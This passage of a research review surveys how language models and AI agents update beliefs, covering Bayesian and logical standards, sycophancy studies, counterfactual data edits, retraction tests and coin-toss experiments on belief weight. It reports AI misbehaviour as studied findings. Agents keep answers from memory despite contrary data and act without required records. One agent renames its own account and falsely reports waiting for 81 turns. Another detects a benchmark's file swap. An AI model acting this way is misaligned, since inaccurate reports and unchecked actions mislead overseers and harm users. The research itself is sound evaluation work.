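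This flexibility can excuse almost any response, but Gershman argues that Bayes' rule allows only one result if someone measures the prior and the likelihoods separately or sets them by design. In one experiment he describes, people chose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. Some were told that a bandit occasionally replaced gold with rocks, and others that a tycoon occasionally replaced rocks with gold. Rocks are weaker evidence about a mine if a bandit may have put them there, and participants learned more from rocks in the tycoon condition. They still showed some general optimism that the instructions did not explain. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by telling it how often documents are staged, and by whom, before showing it any.

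In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues obtain a model's prior, likelihood and posterior ratios in separate conversations, then compare its actual update with the one that Bayes' rule implies. Larger models were more consistent. But the measure is a correlation, so a model that always moved half as far as it should on a logarithmic scale could still get a perfect score. A consistency test also cannot show that the model's starting assumptions were sensible. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) describes a harder case, in which new information fits several possible states of the world and does not establish which is true. Philosophers have no agreed way to work out which is the most likely.

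### The logical standard

Logic offers a standard that needs no probabilities. The dominant theory is known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences K that already includes everything that follows from them. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent. The basic postulates for revision are:

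- **Closure:** K * p includes everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** K * p includes p.
- **Inclusion:** K * p includes nothing that is not in K + p.
- **Vacuity:** if p does not contradict K, then K * p is the same as K + p.
- **Consistency:** K * p is consistent as long as p itself is.
- **Extensionality:** logically equivalent inputs lead to the same result.

Suppose the travel assistant reads that Equatorial Guinea's capital is now Ciudad de la Paz. Success requires it to accept this, and Consistency requires it to stop believing that the capital is Malabo. Closure requires it to accept what follows from its beliefs, so it cannot accept the new capital and still conclude that a trip to the capital is a trip to Malabo.

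The other postulates require little when an input contradicts K. Vacuity does not apply, and Inclusion holds automatically because K + p is contradictory and so, in classical logic, contains every sentence. A reasoner who responded to any contradiction by discarding everything, even unrelated beliefs, except the new sentence and its consequences would satisfy all six postulates. Logicians have proposed further conditions that confine changes to the relevant beliefs.

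The Success postulate is a more basic problem for detectors because it requires the reasoner to believe every input. By this standard, a model that rejects a forged notice has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the postulates and describes several theories that drop it. In credibility-limited revision, the reasoner revises its beliefs only if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. In selective revision, the reasoner may accept only part of an input, such as the claim that the capital has moved but not the claim that every ministry has moved with it. These theories allow correct refusals, but someone still has to decide which sentences are credible. AGM is most useful after that decision, for checking whether a model that should accept an input has fully updated its beliefs.

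Logicians also distinguish revision, which is learning more about an unchanged world, from updating, which in their narrower sense is learning that the world has changed. The move to Ciudad de la Paz is a change in the world, so the assistant should still name Malabo if a user asks what the capital was in 2020, and a detector should not classify that answer as resistance.

*AGM-Bench* tests seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, against the theory in 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios. The models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but regularly broke Inclusion and a related postulate, Preservation, which the benchmark describes as keeping unrelated beliefs stable. By the formal definition, a reasoner can break Inclusion only when the input is compatible with what it already believes. The Inclusion failures therefore suggest that the models concluded too much from compatible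 inputs, not that they resisted contradictory ones.

The models resisted updating when they had to revise their beliefs several times. AGM barely covers sequences of revisions, so the benchmark adds postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. One requires that if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the reasoner should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had received only the later one. If the assistant learns that the capital has moved and then that it has not, the first report should not affect its plans. The models often kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster over repeated ones. Both named reasoning models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems.

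Belief-R, a dataset that Bryan Wilie and colleagues introduced in 2024, had already revealed both kinds of error. It builds on a finding that people often withdraw a conclusion when they learn of another condition. People conclude that Lisa will study in the library if they are told that she will do so if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Many withdraw that conclusion when they also hear that she will study there if the library is open. Wilie's group tested about 30 models and found that they generally struggled to revise their conclusions when they should. The models that were better at revising often did worse when no revision was needed.

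Small models can also fail to revise their answers even when the source is not in doubt. *DeltaLogic* gives a model a logic problem, makes a minimal change to one premise and asks again. On 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% correctly before the change and 47% after. When the change altered the correct answer, the model kept its old answer 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini-instruct did much better, scoring 95% before and 85% after. Because the premises are given, the model has no reason to suspect forgery, so an unchanged answer is easier to classify as an error than it would be in a conversation about the news.

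### Yielding to unsupported claims

The opposite failure is updating when the input does not justify it. The best-known form is factual sycophancy, in which a model that would otherwise reject a claim endorses it because the user seems to believe it. Researchers have usually explained this as approval-seeking, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and developers train models on such ratings. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is better understood as ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight.

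In one study, researchers took multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. They varied who made the claim and how reliable that source was. The models followed experts and reference works more often than users, and they followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the more trustworthy source. However, an unsupported claim still influenced them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

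The user's false belief shifted the model's answers by similar amounts whether the model was told that the user would see them or that only an independent grader would. This suggests that seeking approval explained little of the shift.

Every suggested answer in these tests was wrong, so scoring by outcomes would count every change as a failure, even one based on a reliable textbook. The researchers' criterion avoids this by judging whether an update is warranted from the support available at the time. In a simple case, it can also give a definite threshold. Suppose a question has ten options, a model is 90% sure of its answer, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other nine. An independent source, whose mistakes are also spread evenly, names a different option. If the source is right 80% of the time, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the model's answer, so the model should keep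 it. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the source's answer. The two answers are equally likely when the source is right 90% of the time, which matches the model's confidence.

The same suggestion can therefore warrant a change in an unsure model but not in a confident one. This complicates the comparison between Claude Opus 5, which seldom adopted suggestions from either users or trustworthy sources, and Claude Sonnet 5, which usually adopted both. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in confidence could explain part of such a contrast, so they also compared each model before and after measures meant to reduce sycophancy, such as a system prompt warning against deference to the user. When deference to users fell, acceptance of claims from reliable sources fell too. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the leading models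 and 0.90 for the open ones.

An experiment on two small open models supports the same conclusion. Out of billions of weights, the researchers found 1,000 that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed nearly the same, but the models also became less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources after making a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all. A model that scores well on a sycophancy test may therefore just be harder to correct, and the only way to find out is to test whether it also accepts good evidence.

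Models can also change their positions over a long session without receiving much evidence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety requests before and after ten rounds of discussion with another model. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases after a debate. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so a shift is not necessarily a mistake. But the kind of argument made little difference. When the other model was trying to persuade it, GPT-5 shifted in 72.7% of cases if the persuader used information, 65.7% if it appealed to empathy and 64.4% if it cited the views of elites. Information would probably have had a clearer advantage if GPT-5 had been weighing the support for each position.

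Geng's group also gave models tasks in which their choice of action implied a position. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's choices shifted in 40.0% of cases but its stated positions shifted in only 24.9%, so measuring stated positions alone would have understated the change.

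## Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer follows

A model can give the answer its evidence supports without using that evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked AI agents which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The right answer is PECAM1. The agents had a file of gene activity in thousands of individual cells, but the researchers had deleted PECAM1 from one version. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 remarked that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and earned full marks under the benchmark's rules.

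Zhang and Li's method uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of one task that differ only in what the evidence supports. If the answer depends on the evidence, it should change when the evidence does. Other researchers create such pairs by swapping a fact in a passage or editing an image. Data files have an advantage over both because a calculation can establish which answer each version supports.

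### Why one run cannot settle the question

Suppose an agent opens the original tendon file, calculates how active each gene is in endothelial cells, finds that PECAM1 stands out, and answers PECAM1. The agent might have answered PAX7 if PAX7 had stood out, or it might have answered PECAM1 whatever the calculation showed. Both kinds of agent can produce the same run on the original file, so grading that run alone can't tell them apart.

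Zhang and Li state this as a general result, which they call observational non-identifiability. An answer depends on the data if different data could have changed it, and a single run doesn't show what the agent would do with different data. Reading the agent's steps or written reasoning doesn't help, because the two agents can match in those too. The one obvious exception is an agent that never opens the file, because its answer cannot depend on what the file contains.

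The result rules out proof from a single run, but a single run can still contain strong hints. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Claude a table of figures on 100 genes and asked it to rank the best drug targets for a colorectal cancer from the table alone. Claude ranked KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which the table did not mention, so stored knowledge had clearly entered the answer. To find out how much that knowledge mattered, Cuccarese needed a second run with codes in place of the gene names, and in that run KRAS ranked fifth.

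### Three edits and a score

For each question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic, a calculation that determines which answer the data support. For the tendon question, the statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. The gene with the largest difference is the answer. They registered the statistic in advance so they could not pick one that suited the results. They then edited the data in three ways.

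| Edit | Change to the tendon file | Answer the data support | Response that follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename cells and donors | PECAM1 | Keep the answer |
| Withdrawal | Delete PECAM1 | None | Change the answer, or state that the data cannot decide |
| Flip | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | Answer PAX7 |

After each edit, they recalculated the statistic on every copy of the measurements in the file. Without this check, an unchanged answer could be correct because some of the original evidence remained in the file.

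The versions must not differ in any other way that an agent could notice. During development, one agent worked out that the researchers had swapped two files because the compression format had kept an original file name. Single-cell files also come with ready-made summaries, which would still have shown the old evidence. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the unedited one, through a single program that removed the summaries and wrote uniform file headers. Each run took place in a fresh folder without web access. The researchers audited all 2,944 runs and found no agent that had looked outside its folder or at the benchmark's answers.

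Their main measure is evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA. Write a(E), a(W) and a(F) for an agent's answers on the original, withdrawal and flipped data, k for the official answer, and k′ for the answer that the flipped data support. Then:

EGA = P[ a(E) = k, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(F) = k′ ]

A model flags W when it states that the withdrawal data do not support an answer. A stricter variant gives no credit for changing the answer without flagging W. The formula does not include null edits, but they show how much answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

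On the tendon question, all 16 runs answered PECAM1 with the original data, for an accuracy of 100%. Only three runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, both flagged the missing gene and switched to PAX7 after the flip, so EGA was 3/16, or 19%. Eleven runs kept PECAM1 after both edits, as expected if they were recalling it. The other two runs, both by GPT-5.6-Terra, kept PECAM1 without a flag when it was missing but followed the flip. They had probably ruled out the other three genes, which are well-known markers of other cell types. Ruling out options can be a sound use of data, so a low EGA does not mean that all the other runs ignored the evidence.

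### How often the answers followed

The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark that draws multiple-choice questions from published single-cell studies. Of its 193 questions on scientific discovery, 22 could be answered with a single statistic from the supplied data. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the official answer. They gave the remaining 18 to five models in three scaffolds, the software that lets a model run code and see the results. Claude Code ran three Claude models and Codex CLI ran two GPT models, each three times per version. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran Claude Sonnet 5 once per version.

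| Agent | Accuracy with data (%) | Accuracy without data (%) | Flips followed (%) | EGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | not tested | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background, so the data added just 12 points. Their average EGA was 41%. They followed the flip in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%, usually without mentioning any conflict. Null edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did (98% agreement in both cases), so chance does not explain these figures.

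Haiku was the least accurate agent and had the highest EGA. Part of its lead comes from the rule that accepts any changed answer after a withdrawal, because Haiku often switched without stating that anything was missing. Under the strict variant, all six agents scored between 17 and 28%, though less accurate agents still tended to score higher. Eighteen questions are too few to rank agents with confidence. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for the share of flips it followed is 39 to 80%.

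### Noticing without acting

An agent can detect that its evidence has changed without changing its answer, which Zhang and Li call noticing without acting. The Claude agents stated that the data could not decide the question in 35% of withdrawal runs, but still gave the official answer in 84% of those. The multiple-choice format partly explains this, since it requires a choice and PECAM1 is a sensible guess. When the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on intact data. Credit for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The option made less difference after flips, where the data do support an answer, and credit fell from 30% to 21%.

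The answer format can't explain why an agent acts without the evidence it needs. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks like refunding a duplicate charge, in which an agent should check certain records before it acts. In 43 tasks, they made one decisive record unavailable. Agents running DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models still acted in about half of the episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes where they acted, the agents had called the tool that should have returned the record. In 22 of the tasks, the researchers instead altered a record so that it ruled the action out, which cut the rate of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points.

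Lin and colleagues also had the requester claim that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The agents then acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 tasks instead of 20 to 23. Perhaps the claim drew the agents' attention to the missing record.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In their running example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", messaged somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. The annotator was also a Claude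 model. Researchers can also code individual reasoning steps for this pattern, as in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where an agent notes that its proposed molecule does not match the measured spectrum and submits it anyway.

### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might fail to change its answer when the evidence is flipped because it analysed the data badly, as often happened in the experiments by Gogleva and colleagues. It might also analyse the data well but then answer from its stored knowledge instead of the result.

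To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions with a code such as G21386, including in the data, the options and the background. The reference statistic still picked out the same option. If poor analysis were the problem, replacing the names with codes should not improve the model's answers.

They raised the share of flips that the Claude agents followed from 58% to 93%, and the agents' EGA from 39% to 69%. Accuracy with the original data fell only from 94% to 91%, while accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. The two GPT models showed the same pattern. Evidently the agents could already do the analysis, but the names had kept them from following it.

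One of the ten questions still leaked its answer. The models recognised the study from its background and recalled its main finding, answering correctly 80% of the time without data or gene names. Leaving that question out makes little difference, and flip-following still rises from 54% to 93%.

A second comparison fits less well with the idea that knowing the official answer held agents back. They followed 62% of flips on runs where they had answered correctly without data, and 57% on the others. If that idea were right, the first figure should be lower. But this comparison mixes different questions, and a model can associate a gene strongly with a cell type without getting the question right. The coded version is the better test because it compares each question with itself.

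Results improved less for withdrawals than for flips, with credit for the old answer after a withdrawal falling from 79% to 52%. The agents checked the three remaining coded genes, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one by elimination.

Hiding names works well as a diagnosis, but it also removes useful knowledge. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five language models made numerical predictions on 20 datasets. When the models had only five examples to learn from, using real variable names instead of anonymous labels raised each model's median R², a measure of how much variation the predictions capture, by 0.25 to 0.51. Stored knowledge should matter more when data are thin, and Cuccarese found this in the drug-target rankings too. Claude's top 20 targets with and without gene names overlapped by 90% for a leukaemia with strong genetic signals and by 75% for a brain cancer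 with weak ones. Codes can also fail to hide a gene's identity, since a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

### When a scientist would distrust the data

A biologist who opened the flipped tendon file would probably suspect that somebody had mixed up two columns. PECAM1 is a standard marker of endothelial cells, and one odd file is weak evidence against that. Gershman uses Strevens's formula to divide blame between a belief and an auxiliary assumption. Suppose the biologist is 99.99% sure that PECAM1 marks these cells and 99.9% sure that the columns are labeled correctly. The formula implies that, after seeing the flipped file, the biologist should still be about 91% sure of PECAM1, so keeping the old answer would be correct.

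The same reasoning gives a different result when the question is which cell type is most common in a particular sample, because nobody could be nearly as sure of that answer in advance. If the starting confidence is 90% and trust in the labels is the same, confidence in the old answer should fall to about 1%. A model that distrusts the labels to a reasonable degree would therefore keep its answers about textbook markers but change its answers about ordinary cell proportions.

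The agents' behaviour only loosely resembles this. They followed 67% of flips that changed cell proportions, not far above the 59% for marker genes, and 81% of flips that moved a gene's activity into a different type of cell, which can look just as strange to a biologist. These percentages are rough because each group has only three to seven questions. The agents' silence about the conflict is better evidence of the difference, since a scientist who rejects a measurement would normally say so. But they had registered something, because only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer reported that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of those that followed the flip.

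Some runs gave a reason for not following the changed data. The gene RHO encodes the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, and one flip moved its activity to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". Zhang and Li object that the agent suspected only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. That is a fair complaint about agents in general, but surprising data deserve more suspicion than unsurprising data, and this agent was open about what it had done. EGA still counts the run as a failure because it measures whether the answer changes with the data, even though sometimes the answer should not change.

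The experiment with coded names cannot show whether the distrust was reasonable, because hiding the names would remove any distrust that depends on knowing the genes, reasonable or not. A better test would add a second, independent dataset with the same reversal. An agent that had reasonably suspected a labelling error should then change its answer.

Changing the answer every time the evidence is flipped is not good judgement either. *InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gave agents plausible but false experimental results, and many models were no better than chance at spotting them. An agent like that could score well on flip tests just by accepting whatever evidence it received.

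### Scores that reward the old answer

Benchmarks compare answers with a fixed key, so if the data change and the key does not, an agent that follows the data loses marks. Zhang and Li measured this with the flip AUC, the probability that a run that followed the changed data scores higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. A good evaluator should have a flip AUC close to 1. The benchmark's own scoring had a flip AUC of 0.11, a low value that was almost guaranteed because its key was fixed.

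Language models acting as judges did no better, even though they saw a condensed record of each analysis and could have noticed that the results did not support the official answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.10. The researchers had given them the official answer, as a benchmark normally would, without telling them that the data might be edited. When the prompt added that matching the official answer was not enough, and that answers without support in the agent's own analysis must score low, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73. The judges still gave some undeserved credit after withdrawals.

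A strict answer key can also hide updating. Zhang and Li ran the Claude agents on four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of synthetic genetics data. In one, the agents had to estimate how much the strength of certain DNA loops differed between patients and controls. The true difference was 2.40, and swapping the two groups made it −2.40. Opus 5.5's answer changed from 1.87 to −1.87, which matched the reversal exactly, but both answers were outside the permitted margin and scored zero.

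Comparing an agent's second answer with a reversed copy of its own first answer avoids this problem. By this measure, the Claude agents' answers followed the edits 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). Stored knowledge helps little with synthetic data, so imprecise analysis probably held the agents back.

Another approach lets the model use its stored knowledge but checks its proposals against data. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes patterns in wildlife records and writes code to test them. The system accepts a pattern only if it also holds in records that the model has not used to tune the code. To test whether accepted patterns follow the data, they reversed five well-known patterns, for example by moving 70% of fungus sightings from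 other seasons into spring. The model kept proposing patterns from stored knowledge, but the ones that passed the test matched the altered data.

### Changed answers that are not updates

Flips and withdrawals detect models that keep an answer when they should change it. They are worse at detecting models that change an answer just because the evidence changed, without working out what the remaining evidence supports. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) introduces a test for this called SimplePriority. A model must choose the candidate that has priority, or the one with the highest score if none does. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again.

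The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, the researchers swap B's score with another candidate's, so the same withdrawal should change the answer. The candidates are only names with numbers attached, so the model has no stored knowledge about them, and the test concerns conclusions it has drawn within the conversation.

Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, got essentially every initial question right. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% where the answer should change and only 46.7% where it should stay. Many had simply abandoned the candidate that lost its priority, which would have looked like almost perfect updating if only the first kind of case had been tested. OLMo-3-7B, for example, scored 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay. Performance varied widely between models, and Qwen3-32B did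 well on both, with 100% and 97.8%.

When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same rose to 74.5%. The explanations also show how some errors arose. In one case, candidate S had lost priority but still had the top score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X instead, writing that it had "the highest score at 774". They had left S out of the comparison, as if losing priority had disqualified it.

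Park and colleagues found a similar gap in two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter, though the models often got the initial question wrong too. When a withdrawal changed the correct answer in those problems, the new answer was always "Unknown", so a model could score well by giving that answer whenever the researchers withdrew anything. The gap was reversed in bAbI, which asks where people are after a series of moves between rooms. Without written reasoning, models scored 64.5% when the answer should stay the same and 56.4% when it should change. Because models don't tend to change their answers on every task, a test needs both kinds of case.

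Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four datasets. Fine-tuning on a dataset raised that accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points on the same dataset, but training on SimplePriority added only 2 to 6 points on the others. The models may have learned the patterns of each task more than a general way of reassessing evidence. All ten models have 32 billion weights or fewer, so larger models may do better.

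Zhang and Li's flips offer some protection against this error because an agent has to reach one particular new answer, but their withdrawal test offers less because standard EGA accepts any change of answer. Adding an edit that removes part of the support but leaves enough to decide the question would help. For instance, if the tendon data came from two independent samples, the researchers could delete PECAM1 from one of them. An agent that reassessed the evidence would check the other sample and keep its answer.

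## Measuring how much new evidence a belief withstands

Editing the evidence can show whether an answer changes, but not how close an unchanged answer came to changing. Suppose two models both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first model should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief's content as the model's current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The current prediction doesn't reveal whether a model's beliefs weigh more than its evidence warrants, which makes it resist correction, or less, which makes it give way too easily.

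### Setting a belief about a coin

Li and colleagues chose coin tosses because the right answer is known exactly. An observer who first considers every rate of heads equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. Only the two counts matter, so a list of 64 tosses and a sentence stating the totals should lead to the same belief.

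The researchers set the model's belief by six routes:

- a record that lists every toss in order
- a summary that gives the number of heads and tails
- a told rate, meaning a probability reported by a source whose past accuracy the prompt describes
- an instruction to assume a certain probability
- a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations to push its prediction up or down
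- a transplant of activations from the end of a long record into a short one

They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which either 25% or 75% were heads, and measured the model's prediction again. The prediction can be measured by taking the probability the model assigns to "H" as its next word, or by asking it to estimate either the number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads. An ideal observer's answers would agree across all three measures.

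### Calculating the weight

To the predictions made after the new tosses, the researchers fitted a formula:

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here p is the new prediction, π is the proportion of heads that the old evidence conveyed, and κ is the proportion of heads among the new tosses. The slope a measures how strongly the prediction still depends on the old evidence, S measures how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight is:

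w = m × a/S

The m new tosses together have a pull of S, so each has a pull of S/m. Dividing a by S/m gives the number of new tosses needed to match the old belief's pull.

For an ideal observer, this number is the amount of old evidence. After n old tosses and m new ones, the observer has seen nπ + mκ heads in n + m tosses and should predict:

p = (1 + nπ + mκ)/(n + m + 2)

The 1 and the 2 come from the starting assumption, which counts as much as two earlier tosses, one of them heads. Matching the terms to the fitted formula gives a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w = m × a/S = m × n/m = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or about 0.78, S is 16/82, or about 0.20, and w is 64.

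Using a ratio also keeps the weight the same when a model always states probabilities too close to 50%, because both slopes shrink by the same factor.

The table below compares the ideal observer with an invented model whose belief is too stiff.

| Old record | New tosses | Ideal prediction | Stiff model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 heads in 64 | None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 48 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
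| 48 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 16 heads in 64 | None | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 16 heads in 64 | 4 heads in 16 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 16 heads in 64 | 12 heads in 16 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The stiff model matches the ideal until the new tosses contradict the old ones. Comparing its predictions for the two old records, with the same new tosses, gives a = (0.70 − 0.26)/0.5 = 0.88. Comparing its predictions for the two sets of new tosses, with the same old record, gives S = (0.74 − 0.70)/0.5 = 0.08. The weight is then 16 × 0.88/0.08 = 176, so the model's belief is as firm as if it had seen 176 tosses instead of 64.

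### What 64 tosses were worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights. When answering without written reasoning, the models treated 64 tosses as equivalent to 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record, and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The table gives the figures, which should all be 64, for the five Qwen models with at least 27 billion weights.

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
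|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no more accurate. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. After a record, every model updated too much on new tosses. After a summary, models could update too much or too little, and for Qwen3-32B the direction of the error depended on the question.

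A single weight can also combine very different answers. Qwen3-235B was given a summary and then sixteen new tosses, and asked how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses. In 74% of its answers, it repeated the proportion in the summary. Its weight of 100 averages these answers with others that did use the new tosses, so a researcher looking for ignored evidence should also examine the individual answers.

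The same conclusion holds without the fitted formula. The researchers picked out records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, then followed both with the same 16 tosses. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved about equally after both, and only when the question was about the next toss.

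A line break changed how strongly Llama-3.1-8B responded to new coin tosses. The model saw a record of 64 tosses followed by sixteen new ones. When the new tosses were on a separate line, the probability it gave to heads as the next word rose with their share of heads at a slope of 0.36, well above the ideal 0.20. When they were on the same line as the record, the slope was zero. In a test that used only the second layout, the model would have seemed to ignore new evidence altogether.

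### A rate that would not move

The belief most resistant to new evidence was a probability the model had been told. Llama-3.1-8B read that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, then saw sixteen tosses. When the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, the sixteen tosses had no measurable effect on the answer, so they could not put an upper limit on the report's weight, measured in tosses. When they asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the same report had the weight of 54 tosses. The other five models with up to 32 billion parameters revised the reported probability under both questions.

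The prompt described the source's past reports as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Since the source could be wrong, it would not make sense to hold on to the reported rate regardless of the evidence. If the 95% source reports a 0.75 probability of heads but only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, Bayes' rule cuts the probability that the source is right from 95% to about 1%, assuming a wrong report would leave every rate equally likely. The predicted probability of heads should then fall to about 0.28.

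If the prompt instead tells a model to treat the probability as exactly 0.75 regardless of any observations, a model that keeps to 0.75 is following the instruction, not resisting evidence. No model revised an instructed probability when asked for the expected number of heads, but several did when asked about the next toss.

### Writing the counts down

Three of the Qwen models came much closer to the ideal when they reasoned in writing before answering. In their answers about the next toss, 64 old tosses counted as 58 to 67, whether they were given as a record or as a summary. In their reasoning, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total, so the old evidence received its proper weight.

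The answers depended on these written counts even when the counts were wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, the miscount implied a different result from the true count, and 179 of those answers matched the miscount. Written reasoning did not produce the same consistency when models were told a rate, because a report contains no tosses to count. The models had to combine the source's reliability with the new tosses, and they used different rules to do so.

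Some leading models do well with little or no written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66, though its reasoning could not be switched off entirely. GPT-6 Sol gave them 67 to 72 when they were presented as a record but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. The errors in the nine open models are therefore not inherent to language models, although the replies alone do not show how the better models reached their figures.

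### An answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues suggest that the open models keep an answer without keeping the evidence behind it. On this account, a model has no internal count of the tosses that support its prediction. It recomputes the prediction from the text it can attend to each time it answers, so the belief withstands new evidence only to the extent that the model recovers the earlier evidence from that text. A summary gives the proportion of heads directly, so a model can repeat the proportion without using the total number of tosses.

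To test whether Llama-3.1-8B keeps an internal tally, the researchers let it process a full record of 64 tosses, then blocked later positions in the text from attending to the first 48. A tally could have survived because the model had already read those tosses. But the prediction's dependence on the record fell to 34% of its former strength, and the belief's weight fell from about 14 tosses to 4. The researchers note that this fits their account but does not rule out a separate store of weight.

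Steering vectors provide a second test because they set a prediction without adding supporting text to the context. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a vector added once could make the model predict as if it had read a different record. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in the Llama model and 24% in the Qwen model, while ordinary records kept 42% and 43% of their effect. A passage of the same length about a town library left the vector's effect in place, which suggests that the new evidence weakened it rather than the extra text.

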